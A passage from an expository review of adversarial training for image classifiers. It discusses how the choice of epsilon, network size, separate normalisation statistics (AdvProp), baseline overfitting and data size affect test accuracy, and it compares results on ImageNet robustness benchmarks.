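**Epsilon.** Researchers who want a robust model choose epsilon to match an attacker, often 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Those who want a lower test error can choose the value that works best on validation images, which is often much smaller. This difference explains some of the disagreement in the literature. Kurakin and colleagues used up to 16 brightness levels on ImageNet, whereas Xie and colleagues used at most 4 in most experiments. With an epsilon of 6 and seven attack steps, AdvProp raised B7's accuracy slightly further, to 85.3%, while accuracy with ordinary adversarial training fell from 85.1% to 85.0%.

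Larger networks tolerate stronger noise, as the EfficientNet results show and as Goodfellow and colleagues had found on MNIST. B7 gained 0.6 points of accuracy from usual adversarial training, without separate statistics. In the large networks, the internal values for clean and adversarial images seem to be more alike, so mixing them does less damage. But ResNet-200 is also large and lost 1.4 points, so size alone is not enough. Xie and colleagues left open which part of the design matters.

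Separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images help most where capacity is limited. Compared with usual adversarial training, they raised accuracy by 0.9 points on the small B0 network and by 0.1 on the larger B7. But shared statistics can't explain every loss of accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained B3 on adversarial images alone, with no mixture to separate, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. Finishing the training on clean images brought B3 to within 0.2 points of the ordinary network, and the same schedule put B7 0.3 points ahead of its ordinary counterpart.

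**Overfitting in the baseline.** Adversarial training can help as a regulariser if the ordinary network overfits. This fits the gains on small datasets and the lower accuracy on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues' networks underfitted. It may not fully explain the AdvProp results, because part of the benefit remains under strong regularisation. On EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp added 0.9 points of accuracy to a baseline with simple image preparation and 0.7 points to one that already used a learned augmentation policy. On EfficientNet-B0, the same attack added 0.3 points to the simple baseline and took 0.2 points from the stronger one.

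Adversarial training is more likely to raise the test error when there is more training data. More data leaves less overfitting to correct, and it lets an ordinary network learn more of the weak clues that adversarial training removes. Unlabelled data is a partial exception. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists several gains for large models in semi-supervised training, where only some of the examples have labels.

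These factors interact, and hardly any experiment varies more than two of them at once. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) comes closer than most. Chu trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST digits with one-step noise limited in the L1, L2 or maximum norm (the maximum-norm version is FGS). Chu trained ten times at each epsilon and measured the gap between training and test accuracy, then repeated this for different network widths, network depths and image sizes.

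Wider and deeper networks did not have a dramatically larger gap, although older theoretical bounds grow quickly with width and depth. Images of 196 pixels produced a larger gap than images of 3,136 pixels. In many cases, the slope of the gap against epsilon decreased as epsilon grew.

The measurements don't show whether adversarial training helps with so few digits, because Chu reports the gap without the test error and doesn't specify whether the accuracies are for clean or attacked digits. A wider gap under attack could occur with fewer errors on clean digits, just as a narrower gap occurred with more such errors in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

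### Noise and damage of other kinds

Test error also depends on which test images one uses. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected robustness to adversarial noise with the error under random noise. For a linear model, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ also has standard deviation $\sigma$ along the direction that leads to the decision boundary, whatever the number of inputs. If the noise causes an error with probability $\mu$, the boundary is at a distance of

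$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23.

Deep networks came close to this formula on most test images. Moving the boundary away from an image should therefore also reduce errors under Gaussian noise, and Ford and colleagues confirmed this on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD. Training on Gaussian noise reduced these errors more, while adversarial training moved the boundary further. Ford and colleagues saw no contradiction between fewer errors under noise and the loss of clean accuracy, since noisy and clean images are different test sets.

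AdvProp's gains were also much larger on difficult images than on ordinary ones. ImageNet-C contains images damaged in 15 ways, such as by blur or noise, at five levels of severity. A network's score is its mean corruption error, where lower is better.

| Training of B7 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C, corruption error | ImageNet-A, hard photographs | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 59.4% | 37.7% | 21.8% |
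| Usual adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.0% | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 26.6% |

Stylized-ImageNet replaces an image's texture but keeps the shapes, so a higher score suggests that the network relies less on texture. AdvProp and standard adversarial training perform almost equally well on ordinary photographs, but AdvProp does much better on damaged and unusual ones. In the speech and birdsong results, adversarial training likewise helped most on recordings that differed from the training data. A clean test set from the same source as the training images can therefore miss much of the benefit, or show a loss where a harder test set would show a gain.
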